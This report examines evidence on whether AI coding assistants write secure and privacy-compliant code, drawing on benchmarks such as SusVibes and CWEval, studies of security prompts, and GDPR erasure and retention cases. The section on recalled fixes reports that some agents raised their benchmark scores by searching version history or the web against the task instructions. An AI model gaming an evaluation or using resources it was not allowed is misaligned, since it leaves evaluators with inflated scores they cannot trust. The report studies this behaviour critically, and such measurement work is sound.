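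The scores for GPT-6 Astra and the three models it is compared with come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The November 2026 score for Fable 5.2 comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent program, and Codex is OpenAI's.

| Model and agent | Functional | Functional and secure | Working solutions that are insecure | Cases of copied or recalled fixes |
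|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% | 1 |

The share of agents' solutions that both work and are secure rose from 7.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 to between 32% and 37% with the four strongest models in the table. But the share that work, whether or not they are secure, rose by a similar amount, so the gap between the two shares is almost the same for GPT-6 Astra (48.0 points) as for Claude Sonnet 4 (47.5). Google's models followed the same pattern on CWEval.

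Small differences at the top of the table mean little. The published percentages fit a total of 179 scored tasks, of which Fable 5.1 solved 66 securely and GPT-6 Astra solved 61. Endor Labs excludes from the total some tasks whose security tests require details that an agent could hardly guess. Each agent attempted each task only once, and with so few tasks, the margin of error on each score is about seven percentage points either way.

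Some tasks require understanding parts of the project that the request doesn't mention. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes one from the home-automation program Home Assistant, whose original code let anyone on the network read the error log. The log was a plain file at a fixed address, and the server delivered such files without checking who requested them. Fable 5.1 read the project's login and file-serving code and put the log behind a login check. No other combination on the leaderboard at the time solved this task securely.

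### Scores inflated by recalled fixes

Each SusVibes task comes from a published fix, so the right answer is public. Early scores were too high partly because agents recovered those fixes instead of working out their own. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports 182 confirmed cases from a review of the leaderboard. In 137 of them, the model reproduced a fix from its training data. Other agents found the fix in the project's version history or on the web, which the instructions prohibited. In six cases, the agent read a corrected copy of the code that happened to be in its working folder.

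Recall can be hard to prove, because two programmers may arrive at the same short fix independently. The stronger evidence was long comments reproduced word for word, repeated typing errors, and ID numbers of vulnerabilities the task never mentioned. An AI model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, so the counts depend partly on its judgement.

When Endor Labs tightened its checks and scoring in June 2026, the share of solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code that were both functional and secure fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Part of the re-evaluation corrected a scoring error. The old method counted how many tests failed, regardless of which ones. One task from the image library Pillow allowed up to three functional failures, so a solution that failed two tests was scored as secure even though one of them was the security test.

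Removing recalled fixes creates a different distortion, because Endor Labs then counts those tasks as unsolved, even though the agent might have solved them without the memory. This changes the order of the models. With recalled fixes included, Opus 5 scored 46.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 41.3%. With recalled fixes counted as failures, Opus 5 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% (Endor Labs later lists 36.9%). If those tasks were dropped from the total, both models would score about 40%.

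Fable 5.2's functional score is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is 22 points lower than Fable 5.1's, but Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions as recalled. The lower proportion of insecure code among its working solutions (43%) may also reflect which solutions were removed. Endor Labs' headline calls the model "not more secure" than its predecessor, which is fair because their security scores are identical.

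A benchmark score that depends on recalling published fixes overstates how well an agent would perform on a company's private code, because most new features have no published fix to recall. As Compagna acknowledges, a developer would have no reason to object to a recalled fix in ordinary work, because the resulting code is secure.

### Other industry figures

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tests models on a fixed set of 80 tasks and repeats the test as new models appear. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reported in July that the company had followed more than 100 models for a year and that the pass rate was stuck at 56%. The rate measures only security, so it doesn't show how much of the code worked. By the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described progress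 as slow, with Claude and GPT-6 models at the top of the leaderboard.

An average over 100 models doesn't reliably show what developers get, because most developers use a few of the strongest. The average can also stay flat while the best models improve, if weaker models keep being added. Santos de Moura and colleagues found improvement in every model family over roughly the same period, so Veracode's flat average doesn't show that the technology has stalled.

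Checkmarx, another security vendor, paid for a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report but said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Kabanov ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 tasks from two existing security benchmarks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test, a gap of at least 47 percentage points.

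The oldest widely quoted figure is from 2022, when Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for them were vulnerable. They chose scenarios in which particular weaknesses could arise, and they didn't test whether the programs worked. The figure describes an early autocomplete tool and can't serve as a baseline for later models, which researchers have tested on different tasks.

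### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can do much better on security in one study than in another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between how often its code works and how often it is also secure is 13 points on CWEval and 47.5 points in the Endor Labs test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that worked and was secure in 66% of attempts on CWEval, but in only 15.1% in the Endor Labs test, where it ran in the agent program Cursor. Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, while Santos de Moura and colleagues gave the models no such instruction on CWEval, so a lack of security instructions doesn't explain the worse results in the Endor Labs test.

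Task selection is probably a large part of the explanation. CWEval uses tasks in which a weakness is possible, while SusVibes uses tasks in which a human programmer actually introduced one that stayed in the project until someone found it. Such flaws are likely to be harder to avoid than average. A benchmark of randomly chosen programming tasks would presumably give much lower rates, since many tasks, such as changing the colour of a button, have little to do with security.

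The size of the task also matters. Solutions average about 10 lines in CWEval and 175 in SusVibes, where the security of the new code can also depend on files elsewhere in the project. SusVibes tasks average 3.5 security tests each, and a solution has to pass all of them. Because the two benchmarks differ in both task selection and size, comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

Insecure code already in a project can make an agent's work less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) compared agents working next to secure and insecure code. In 96 tasks that involved adding a web application to a repository containing others, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the code had to handle memory safely, the average difference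 was 35.4%. In 76.5% of cases, the agents' explanations cited code elsewhere in the project as the example they had followed, and in 69.9% the agents recognised the vulnerability. A benchmark that shows the model only one short file can't capture this effect.

The agent program around the model also affects the results. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in both Claude Code and Cursor. In Claude Code, the model's code was both functional and secure on 19.6% of tasks. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reports 29% in Cursor, a difference of 17 tasks. Timeouts and recalled fixes lowered the Claude Code score and may explain part of the gap.

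Studies also define failure differently. CWEval and SusVibes run the program and check whether an attack succeeds or a security test fails. Veracode relies on static analysis, which can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. For example, Santos de Moura and colleagues recount that an automatic tool found the targeted weakness in 18% of one set of Copilot programs, while human inspectors found it in 74%.

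Finally, some headline figures include code that doesn't work and others leave it out. The SusVibes result for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 can be reported in at least three ways. Of all its attempts, 45% worked but were insecure, while of its working solutions, 79% were insecure. And 88% of its attempts failed to produce code that was both working and secure, including the 43% that didn't work. The 79% is most relevant to a developer who discards broken code, but only for tasks as hazardous as these.

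### The missing human baseline

None of these results shows whether coding assistants write less secure code than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to developers working without an assistant, under a realistic time limit, and run the same tests on their code.

SusVibes doesn't provide a fair comparison with human programmers, although they wrote the original features. Zhao and colleagues selected only features that the programmers had first implemented insecurely, so the original code scores 100% on the functional tests and 0% on the security tests. An agent that scores 12% or 37% hasn't beaten human programmers in general, because the benchmark leaves out features that people implemented securely at the first attempt. The corrected versions aren't a fair standard either, because the programmers who wrote them already knew what the flaw was.

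The right response to these failures depends on how often human developers fail the same tasks. If developers failed as often as agents, companies would mainly need better testing for all their code. If developers did much better, that would be a reason to keep agents away from security-sensitive work. Even at equal failure rates, agents could pose a greater risk because they can write far more code in a day and so introduce more flaws.

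Other gaps are easier to fill. SusVibes covers only Python, and CWEval covers only single functions. Neither benchmark tests whether code meets privacy requirements about why a company collects personal data or how long it keeps the data, so they provide almost no evidence on how often generated code breaks these requirements.

### Vulnerabilities found in the field

Counting flaws in released software would avoid the problem of artificial tasks. Researchers at Georgia Tech try to do this with the Vibe Security Radar, which counts published vulnerabilities that they trace to AI-written code. Such a count can prove that flaws from coding assistants reach real software, which no benchmark can do, but it is much less useful for estimating how common those flaws are.

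Attributing a flaw to an AI tool requires evidence that the tool wrote the faulty code. Some coding agents add their name to the record of each change. Autocomplete tools generally leave no such trace, and neither does copying a function from a chat window, so a count based on these traces will miss many cases. It can also wrongly include cases where an agent's name is on the change but the developer wrote or edited the faulty lines. And if the agent copied a flaw from older code in the same project, as in Vechev's experiments, it isn't obvious whether to count the flaw as the agent's or the original programmer's.

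Published vulnerabilities are an unrepresentative sample. They come mostly from software that outsiders can inspect or that many people use, while a flaw in a company's internal tool may never become public. Many flaws also take years to surface, so recent code looks more secure than it is.

A rising count would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. It could mean that assistants are writing less secure code, but the count would also rise if they wrote more code of the same quality, if more tools labelled their changes, or if researchers searched harder for flaws. To turn the count into a rate, researchers would need to know how much of the software they examined was written by AI, and to compare that rate with human programmers', they would need to know how many vulnerabilities were found in a comparable amount of human-written code.

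## Does asking for secure code produce secure code?

Asking for secure code usually helps, and naming the specific risk usually helps more than a general request. The gain can be large on small tasks, but it was much smaller in large existing projects. When researchers told a coding agent working on such projects exactly which type of weakness to avoid, it completed only six more of 186 tasks securely. Many developers don't ask for secure code at all, and only about 15% of the standing instruction files they write for coding agents cover security.

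### Five levels of explicitness

A function that writes each incoming message to a log can let an attacker forge entries by sending a message with a line break. A developer can handle this risk in the prompt in at least five ways.

| Level | What the developer adds to the request | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Whether security matters here at all |
| General reminder | "Make it secure." | Which dangers to guard against |
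| Named weakness type | "Avoid CWE-117, log injection." | Whether to remove line breaks, encode them or reject the message |
| Concrete rule | "Remove all line breaks from the message before writing it." | Whether other text in the entry, such as a sender's name, needs the same treatment, and whether other characters are dangerous |
| Test | A test that sends a message with a line break and a fake entry, and fails unless the log grows by exactly one entry | How to stop attacks that the test doesn't try |

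The rule applies to every message, but it specifies one remedy, which may be the wrong one if administrators read the log in a web browser. The test doesn't specify a remedy, but it tries only one attack and needs to be paired with a functional test.

All five versions leave the privacy requirement unstated, so the code would still write Anna's email address to disk. The more explicit versions also require the developer to know more. Anyone can ask for secure code, but a developer must have heard of log injection to name it, and needs some idea of how the attack works to write the rule or the test.

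### General reminders

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 with its usual prompts, which never mention security, and with prompts that added one sentence: "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability". With one attempt per task, the added sentence raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure by about four percentage points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and by less than one for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share fell from 39.6% to 36.9% because fewer of its programs worked (66%, down from 72%), though those that did were no less secure than before.

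Other results for older or smaller models are just as mixed. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that standing instructions to apply security best practices cut the average vulnerability rate of five models from 64.8% to 60.8% on 50 prompts, with almost no change in memory allocation flaws. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reminder raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 28.9% to 44.4% for one Qwen model, but lowered it from 22.2% to 11.1% for another. Each rate is based on nine tasks with five attempts at each, so the drop amounts to five programs.

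Prompt phrasing may explain some of the disagreement. *The Language of Security* (2026), which tested open models, reports that particular phrases and their position in the prompt affect how likely the code is to be insecure.

### Naming the weakness

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests at three levels of explicitness about security, using the same CWEval tasks and six models that anyone can download. At the most explicit level, the request listed a few weakness types that another LLM had predicted for the task from its description, without seeing the benchmark's answer. Software then looked up each type in the CWE catalogue and added its description and standard remedies to the request.

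The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was both functional and secure, so the figures are higher than they would be for single attempts.

| Model | No mention of security | General reminder | Weakness types named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3 | 30.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.5 | 48.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 57.1 | 65.5 |
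| Qwen3-14B | 52.9 | 68.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 61.9 | 69.6 |

For the largest model in each family, the reminder alone brought most of the gain, and naming weakness types added only two or three points. The smallest model gained nothing from the reminder but almost 13 points from the named types. Perhaps stronger models can identify the relevant weakness from a general reminder, while weaker ones need it named. The two largest models are also the newest, so size may not explain the difference.

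The named types have to be the right ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the predicted types with random ones on another benchmark, CyberNative, the share of code rated safe fell from 91% to 44%. With only the numbers and names of the predicted types, and no description or remedy, the share was 88%. This suggests that the models could already write the defence and mainly needed to be prompted to use it. Long lists of types reduced the safe share, which peaked at three to five types and fell below 40% for C++ code with 100 types. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) similarly reports that irrelevant or imprecise hints often made the code less secure.

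Across six current commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the share of code rated safe on CyberNative tasks rose from 22% when the prompt didn't mention security to 84% with a simple reminder and 95% when the prompt named vulnerability types. A small classifier rated the code, with no separate test, and agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated Python programs. The ratings don't measure whether the code worked, and some tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe function.

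The gains were smaller on whole applications. Xu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B write complete web back ends, the server side of web applications, for the BaxBench benchmark. When the prompt didn't mention security, 33.8% of the back ends were functional and secure. Adding the security reminder raised this to 37.3%, and naming the vulnerability types raised it to 42.2%.

### Knowing the danger in a large project

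Zhao and colleagues compared three wordings of the security request on SusVibes, using only SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The general version was a reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. In the "self-selection" version, the agent also received a list of the weakness types in the benchmark and had to pick the most relevant ones before changing any code. In the "oracle" version, the researchers told the agent which weakness type applied to the task.

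| Wording | Functional | Functional and secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Self-selection | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Oracle | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even when the request included the true vulnerability type, nearly three-quarters of the working solutions were insecure. Every version of the request included the general security reminder, so the experiment can't show how much the reminder helped.

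When the agent chose the weakness types itself, it listed on average 7.2 per task, while the tasks had only 1.1 true types. Recall, the share of true types that appeared on the agent's list, was 0.667 for secure solutions and lower for the rest, including 0.561 for solutions that worked but were insecure. So the agent often wrote a flaw of a type it had just listed.

A weakness type describes a kind of mistake, but the agent still has to find where that mistake could occur in the project and what would prevent it. In Django's password check, for example, a faster response reveals which usernames exist. An agent told to avoid timing differences might compare passwords in constant time, a standard defence, but still return early for accounts that have no usable password. The problem probably gets worse when a feature spans several files. With the general reminder, 15.4% of the agent's solutions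 were functional and secure when the reference solution changed one file, but only 3.0% were when it changed more than two.

Focusing on security also seems to have distracted the agent from building the feature. With self-selection, some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been both functional and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent neglected functional requirements or unusual inputs.

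Newer agents may make better use of a hint. The strongest agents on Endor Labs' version of the benchmark score about 37% with only a general instruction to follow best practices, more than twice Claude Sonnet 4's score when it was told the true vulnerability type. Those scores don't show how much a more specific hint would help the newer agents.

### Concrete rules and their side effects

A concrete rule specifies the fix, but an agent may treat everything the rule mentions as a feature to build. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each build 100 web applications twice. The two requests for each application were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security rules. These included scrambling stored passwords with a strong algorithm, letting users act only on their own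 data, and keeping secrets out of the code.

Automatic scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13 to 14 with it, a drop of roughly a third for both agents. High-severity problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall improvement came from fewer problems with settings, such as missing security headers and overly detailed error messages. An agent chooses these settings when it builds an application from scratch, but in an existing project they are already in place. Andročec therefore expects such a paragraph to help less with changes to existing code, as in SusVibes.

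The rules also made the applications bigger, roughly doubling the average number of outside software packages each one listed, from about three to more than six. Twenty of the descriptions for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, mentioned no users or accounts. With the rules, 95% of the applications built from these descriptions included a login or session package, compared with 45% without the rules. High-severity warnings about outside packages in the Node.js applications rose from 198 to 344, roughly in line with the number of packages.

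Many of those warnings depended on a choice the rules left open. For example, the rules required strong password hashing but didn't specify a package. Some agents picked `bcrypt`, which installs other packages with known flaws, and some picked `bcryptjs`, which does the same job without them. All 67 applications that used `bcrypt` or one of two similar database packages had high-severity warnings, while the 12 that used only alternatives had none. The agents made these choices themselves, so the comparison isn't controlled, but naming the package in the request would be easy to try.

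These are unconfirmed scanner reports. The paragraph also made the request longer and the applications more elaborate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the security rules from that of asking for more.

### Tests as part of the request

Liang and colleagues gave models security and functional tests along with the request, then judged the code with tests the models never saw. They used 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks. Showing the tests raised the share of code that was both functional and secure by 19.3 percentage points on average. The share rose in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 22.2% to 73.3% on CWEval tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on another benchmark. With so few tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant.

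Part of the gain came from clearer functional requirements, since functional tests alone also improved all three models on CWEval. Passing the visible tests didn't guarantee that a program was secure or even correct. When the models had seen the tests in advance, 73 of the 389 programs that passed them (19%) failed the hidden tests. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but accepted addresses that an attacker had disguised in ways those tests didn't cover.

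### What developers actually write

Coding agents read standing instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session, so a team can state a security requirement once instead of in every request. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public projects. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the files, implementation details in 70.8% and a description of the project's architecture in 68.1%, but only 14.8% covered security.

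A file may omit security for good reason, because the project faces few threats or keeps its security rules in other documents that the agent can read. Even when a file does mention security, it may contain only a general reminder. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind describe what the files contain, not how closely agents follow them.

There is less evidence on everyday prompts, but none of the first prompts that Bappy and colleagues observed mentioned security. Vague requests may also make code less secure. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models introduced more vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C/C++ as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent.

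### Could the assistant ask?

An assistant could ask questions when a request is unclear. For the message log, it might ask who can send messages, what software reads the log, and whether the messages contain personal data. Most agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues would welcome clarifying questions.

The experiments on security wording provide little evidence about whether assistants would ask questions, because nobody was there to answer. Andročec ran both agents without a user present, and the SusVibes agents could investigate only the project. An agent given a password rule for an application without users had to ignore the rule or build something to satisfy it.

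The SusVibes results suggest why useful questions would be hard to choose. If the agent had asked the developer about every weakness type on its list, the developer would have faced about seven questions per task, roughly nine in ten of them about something other than the known flaw. At least a third of the true weakness types would never have come up. Some of the questions about other weaknesses might have uncovered real risks, but a developer who gets seven questions for each feature may well stop reading them.

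A question also helps only if the developer can answer it. Someone who knows the product can easily answer "Who can send messages?", but asking "Should I encode line breaks or remove them?" leaves the original problem with a developer who may never have heard of log injection.

### Secure by default, or secure on request?

Xu and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't assume that users understand the security consequences of what they request. In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) report that just over 60% of the 962 programmers in a survey that closed in January 2022 had never been offered training in software security or privacy. If protection depends on how a request is worded, developers who know little about security are the least likely to get it, although they need it most.

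Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) give another argument for secure defaults in *DUALGAUGE*. Each security test in their benchmark specifies an attack and an outcome the attack must not achieve, but lets the program use any defence. They hold that the success of these attacks would be unacceptable in any deployment. If so, the developer doesn't need to decide whether to prevent them or specify that the code should.

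The opposing argument is that protection has drawbacks and the right amount depends on the use. Andročec favours asking for security routinely but wants the requirements to fit each application's trust model, which defines who is trusted and who is a possible threat. In the experiment, the request for a page that asks for a visitor's name and displays a greeting included a rule about password storage, which such a page doesn't need.

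Secure defaults can also override what the user wanted. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the user asks for a C++ program that copies a sentence into a space too small to hold it and then prints the copy. The version they rate as safe avoids the overflow by cutting the sentence short, so it prints only "This is a". A larger space would have been just as safe and preserved the whole sentence.

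Training a model to write secure code by default can reduce its usefulness too. Peng and colleagues tested an older model, CodeLlama 7B, before and after security training with a method called SafeCoder. The share of its programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

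Much of the disagreement goes away if assistants prevent harmful outcomes by default and developers specify the features they need. Hardly any company wants strangers to forge entries in its log, so an assistant can prevent that without being told. Whether an application needs accounts, or whether its search box should accept regular expressions, depends on who will use it. A company's own analysts may need to search with regular expressions, but allowing them on a public website could let an attacker stall the server. Privacy requirements more often need to be stated, because no default retention period would suit every company.

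## Why are privacy rules hard to turn into code?

Privacy laws mostly require a company to limit its use of personal data to what it needs for its purposes. Code needs exact details, such as a list of fields, a number of days or a list of places to delete from. Someone has to decide these details, and the right answers depend on the company, the country and sometimes the individual record. In the few small experiments so far, coding assistants did much better when the request included privacy rules or named a compliance standard, but those experiments didn't test whether anyone could write the right rules for a particular product.

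A developer at an online shop might ask an AI assistant to build customer accounts with a sign-up form, a support chat and a button for deleting the account. The code would have to meet at least three legal requirements: collect only the personal data that is necessary, keep it no longer than needed, and erase it on request.

### Collecting only what is necessary

The European Union's GDPR limits personal data to what is "necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Before anyone can write a sign-up form that meets this demand, the shop has to answer several questions:

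1. What is the purpose? Delivering parcels and recommending products call for different data.
2. Which data does that purpose require? Delivery takes a name and an address, but no date of birth. A shop that sells alcohol also has to know whether the customer is an adult.
3. Would less precise data do? The shop might only need to store that the customer is over 18.
4. Where else do the data go? Any database query, log entry or message to an outside service can carry more than its task needs.

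Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, offers a test for the second and third questions. A company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. This test is stricter than asking whether the data would be useful, but "reasonably" still calls for judgement. For example, if a customer isn't at home, a courier can phone or leave a card, so two shops might both have good reasons for disagreeing about whether they need phone numbers.

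The coding is easy once the shop has decided. To print a delivery label, the program asks the database for four named columns:

```
SELECT name, street, city, postcode FROM customers WHERE id = 4817
```

A programmer in a hurry might write `SELECT *` instead, which fetches every column, including any phone number or date of birth. Both versions can print the same label, so a functional test passes either way. An automatic check could flag the asterisk. But if the programmer had added `phone` to the list of columns, the check couldn't determine whether it belonged there without information about what the shop uses phone numbers for.

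### Keeping it no longer than needed

The GDPR lets a company keep data that identify people for "no longer than is necessary", and gives no number. The Irish guidance asks for "a strict minimum", also without a number. Suppose the shop decides to delete support chats 90 days after they close. The program can run one database command every night:

```
DELETE FROM chats WHERE closed_at < now() - INTERVAL '90 days'
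```

Suppose a shop uses a database command to delete customer chats 90 days after they close. Someone had to choose the 90 days, perhaps because most complaints arrive within three months, and someone had to decide when to start counting. If nobody closes a chat, `closed_at` stays empty and the command never deletes the chat, though it runs without an error. The shop may need to keep a chat with a customer who is suing it, because the chat could be evidence. The command also clears only one table, so photos that customers attached may remain in another system.

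The shop could instead remove identifying details from the chats, since the time limit applies only to data that identify people. But this is hard to do well. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) describes a Danish taxi company that removed identifying details from nine million ride records but kept enough other data to reconstruct those details, and the regulator fined it. The paper adds that anonymising personal data is a form of processing, so the company needs a legal basis for it.

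Companies often haven't decided how long to keep personal data. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists difficulty defining and applying retention periods as one of seven recurring problems. The report is by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, and draws on answers that 764 organisations gave to 32 regulators. A developer who asks how long to keep chats may therefore find that nobody in the company knows.

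### Erasing it on request

Article 17 of the GDPR lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure and five exemptions. Sun and colleagues translate it into four computing tasks: handling requests, deciding which to honour, erasing data from processing systems, and erasing data from storage systems. They also examined the 205 enforcement decisions that cited the article in the GDPR's first five years. Many of those cases show what can go wrong when software has to delete a person's data.

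The program first needs to know which records the law requires the shop to keep. If accounting law requires it to keep invoices for seven years, a deletion request should remove the customer's chats and wish list but leave the invoices, which carry the customer's name and address, so the rule has to differ by type of record. In 78 of the 205 decisions, the organisation had mishandled an exemption, and in 37 of those it had failed to account properly for a law other than the GDPR. An organisation that rightly refuses a deletion request also has to explain why. The betting company Bet365 had to keep Danish betting records for five years, but the regulator still faulted it for not giving the customer that reason.

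An early design choice in the main database can make it hard to erase a customer's data. Programmers often use an email address or phone number as the primary key, the value that identifies a customer and links the customer's records across tables. Deleting that value breaks the links. The French retailer Carrefour and the Danish taxi company Taxa both had this problem, and regulators rejected it as an excuse and ordered them to redesign their databases. An assistant that picks the email address as the key on a project's first day may cause the same problem years later, although the original request had nothing to do with erasure.

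Deleted data can also remain in logs and search indexes. Sun and colleagues studied Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine. Its delete command only marks a document as deleted, and the engine removes the content later. Copies can remain in temporary memory, a record of recent changes and event logs. Elasticsearch has no command for removing one person's data from those logs, so the researchers wrote a script that edits the log files directly.

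Backups are harder still, because Elasticsearch's backup files can't be edited. To erase one person, an administrator has to restore the backup on another server, delete the data there and make a new backup. With a 33-gigabyte collection, restoring and re-creating the backup took about 12 minutes each, and a company with many backups would have to repeat the process for every one. It might prefer to let old backups expire on a schedule and keep a list of deletions to reapply after any restoration. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", but it is unclear how long a company may wait for backups to expire. The EDPB says regulators may need to explain what the phrase means for backups.

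The shop will also have passed data to other companies, such as a courier and a newsletter service. Denmark's regulator criticised a municipality for using an outside company whose system could not delete data on demand. However, telling others about a deletion can be unlawful. Sweden's regulator fined Google €7 million because it had no legal basis for notifying websites when it removed links to their pages from its search results. Yet Article 17 sometimes requires a company that has made data public to inform others of an erasure request. A program could therefore break the law by either always or never forwarding these requests.

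Finally, the shop needs proof that it dealt with the request, but the proof can't be a copy of what it deleted. The Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

Sun and colleagues advise companies to grant doubtful requests, because they found no case in which a regulator penalised a company for granting one it should have refused. But all their cases come from GDPR enforcement, so those cases wouldn't include penalties under accounting or betting laws for destroying records too soon.

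### How developers handle the same decisions

Professional developers often miss these steps too. In *Sorry for bugging you so much* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025), 30 of them extended a health app in a laboratory. Their three tasks, which raised GDPR questions, were to delete a user who had asked to leave, let doctors search past treatments, and email advertisements. One group of ten was told nothing about privacy, a second was told to comply with privacy rules, and a third was told the same and could also message a privacy expert.

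Of the 90 solutions, 79 were not fully compliant. That count includes unfinished work, because only 58 solutions did what the task asked. The group without any mention of privacy produced one fully compliant solution, and the group with the instruction produced three. The group that could contact the expert produced seven, though only four of its ten developers did so.

In the deletion task, 25 developers removed the user from the live database, but only two also removed the user from the backups and left everyone else's data intact. Another developer deleted every backup. The developers knew the backups existed, since their first task had been to repair the backup function. In interviews afterwards, ten said the backups had to be cleared too. Lack of legal knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because several developers knew what to do but hadn't done it.

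### Different laws and changing laws

The same feature may need different code in different places. Horstmann and colleagues note that under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a company may email advertisements until the customer opts out. Under the GDPR, the customer must agree first. Code that sends these emails therefore needs a different default for each group of customers and a way to determine which group a customer belongs to. The CCPA also gives companies more freedom than the GDPR to refuse deletion requests, and the American health-privacy law HIPAA has its own rules on how much data to share.

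A company can solve the problem by applying the strictest rule everywhere only if one rule is a stricter version of the other. This works for the newsletter, since nothing in the CCPA forbids asking for consent, but not when one country requires a company to keep a record for five years and another requires it to erase such records sooner.

Even laws with a common origin can come to differ. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Article 5 of the current *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) contains words that the EU's original does not. For example, it now explicitly applies purpose limitation to data collected "from the data subject or otherwise". Court rulings can also change what a rule requires without changing its wording, and the EDPB lists several cases about erasure that were pending before the EU's Court of Justice in early 2026. An assistant relying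 on its training data could apply an outdated rule, and some developers told Madampe and colleagues that they feared this.

Past enforcement decisions can still reduce the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues compared the 40 erasure decisions from the GDPR's sixth year with those from the first five, and found that 32 involved a mistake that closely matched an earlier one. A list of known mistakes might therefore prevent many violations, and each item is concrete enough to give to a programmer or an assistant. But the list would cover only the kinds of mistake that regulators have already pursued, and avoiding all of them wouldn't guarantee compliance.

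### Data minimisation in Android apps

Liao and Xing built such a list from code by examining how 1,114 open-source Android apps handled data, from permission settings to log entries. Two researchers labelled the practices independently, reconciled their labels and grouped the practices into ten recurring scenarios across five stages of data handling. Each scenario includes a practice that fits data minimisation and a risky one.

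They then turned the scenarios into automatic checks based on static analysis and ran them on released apps with at least ten million downloads each. The analysis succeeded for 9,875 of 14,237 apps and mostly timed out on the rest, so the results under-represent large apps. Almost half of the analysed apps (46.35%) allowed Android to back up their data without restriction, and about a fifth declared permissions they didn't appear to use. The study's headline figure, that 76% of apps showed "data minimization-related evidence", includes good practices, such as deleting old data or leaving fingerprint checks to Android, so it isn't a violation rate.

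The researchers used these results to write 31 coding guidelines, such as defining specific backup rules and not logging raw user input.

To test coding assistants, they wrote 30 requests for complete Android apps, three per scenario. The requests described only features, such as showing the weather near the user's current location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coding tool Cursor each built the apps. The table gives the lowest and highest number of risky instances among the four for each scenario.

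| Stage | Risky practice | Instances per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Declaring a permission that the app never uses | 2–5 |
| Permission | Asking for a permission before a feature needs it | 4–5 |
| Acquisition | Reading every field when a few would do | 3–5 |
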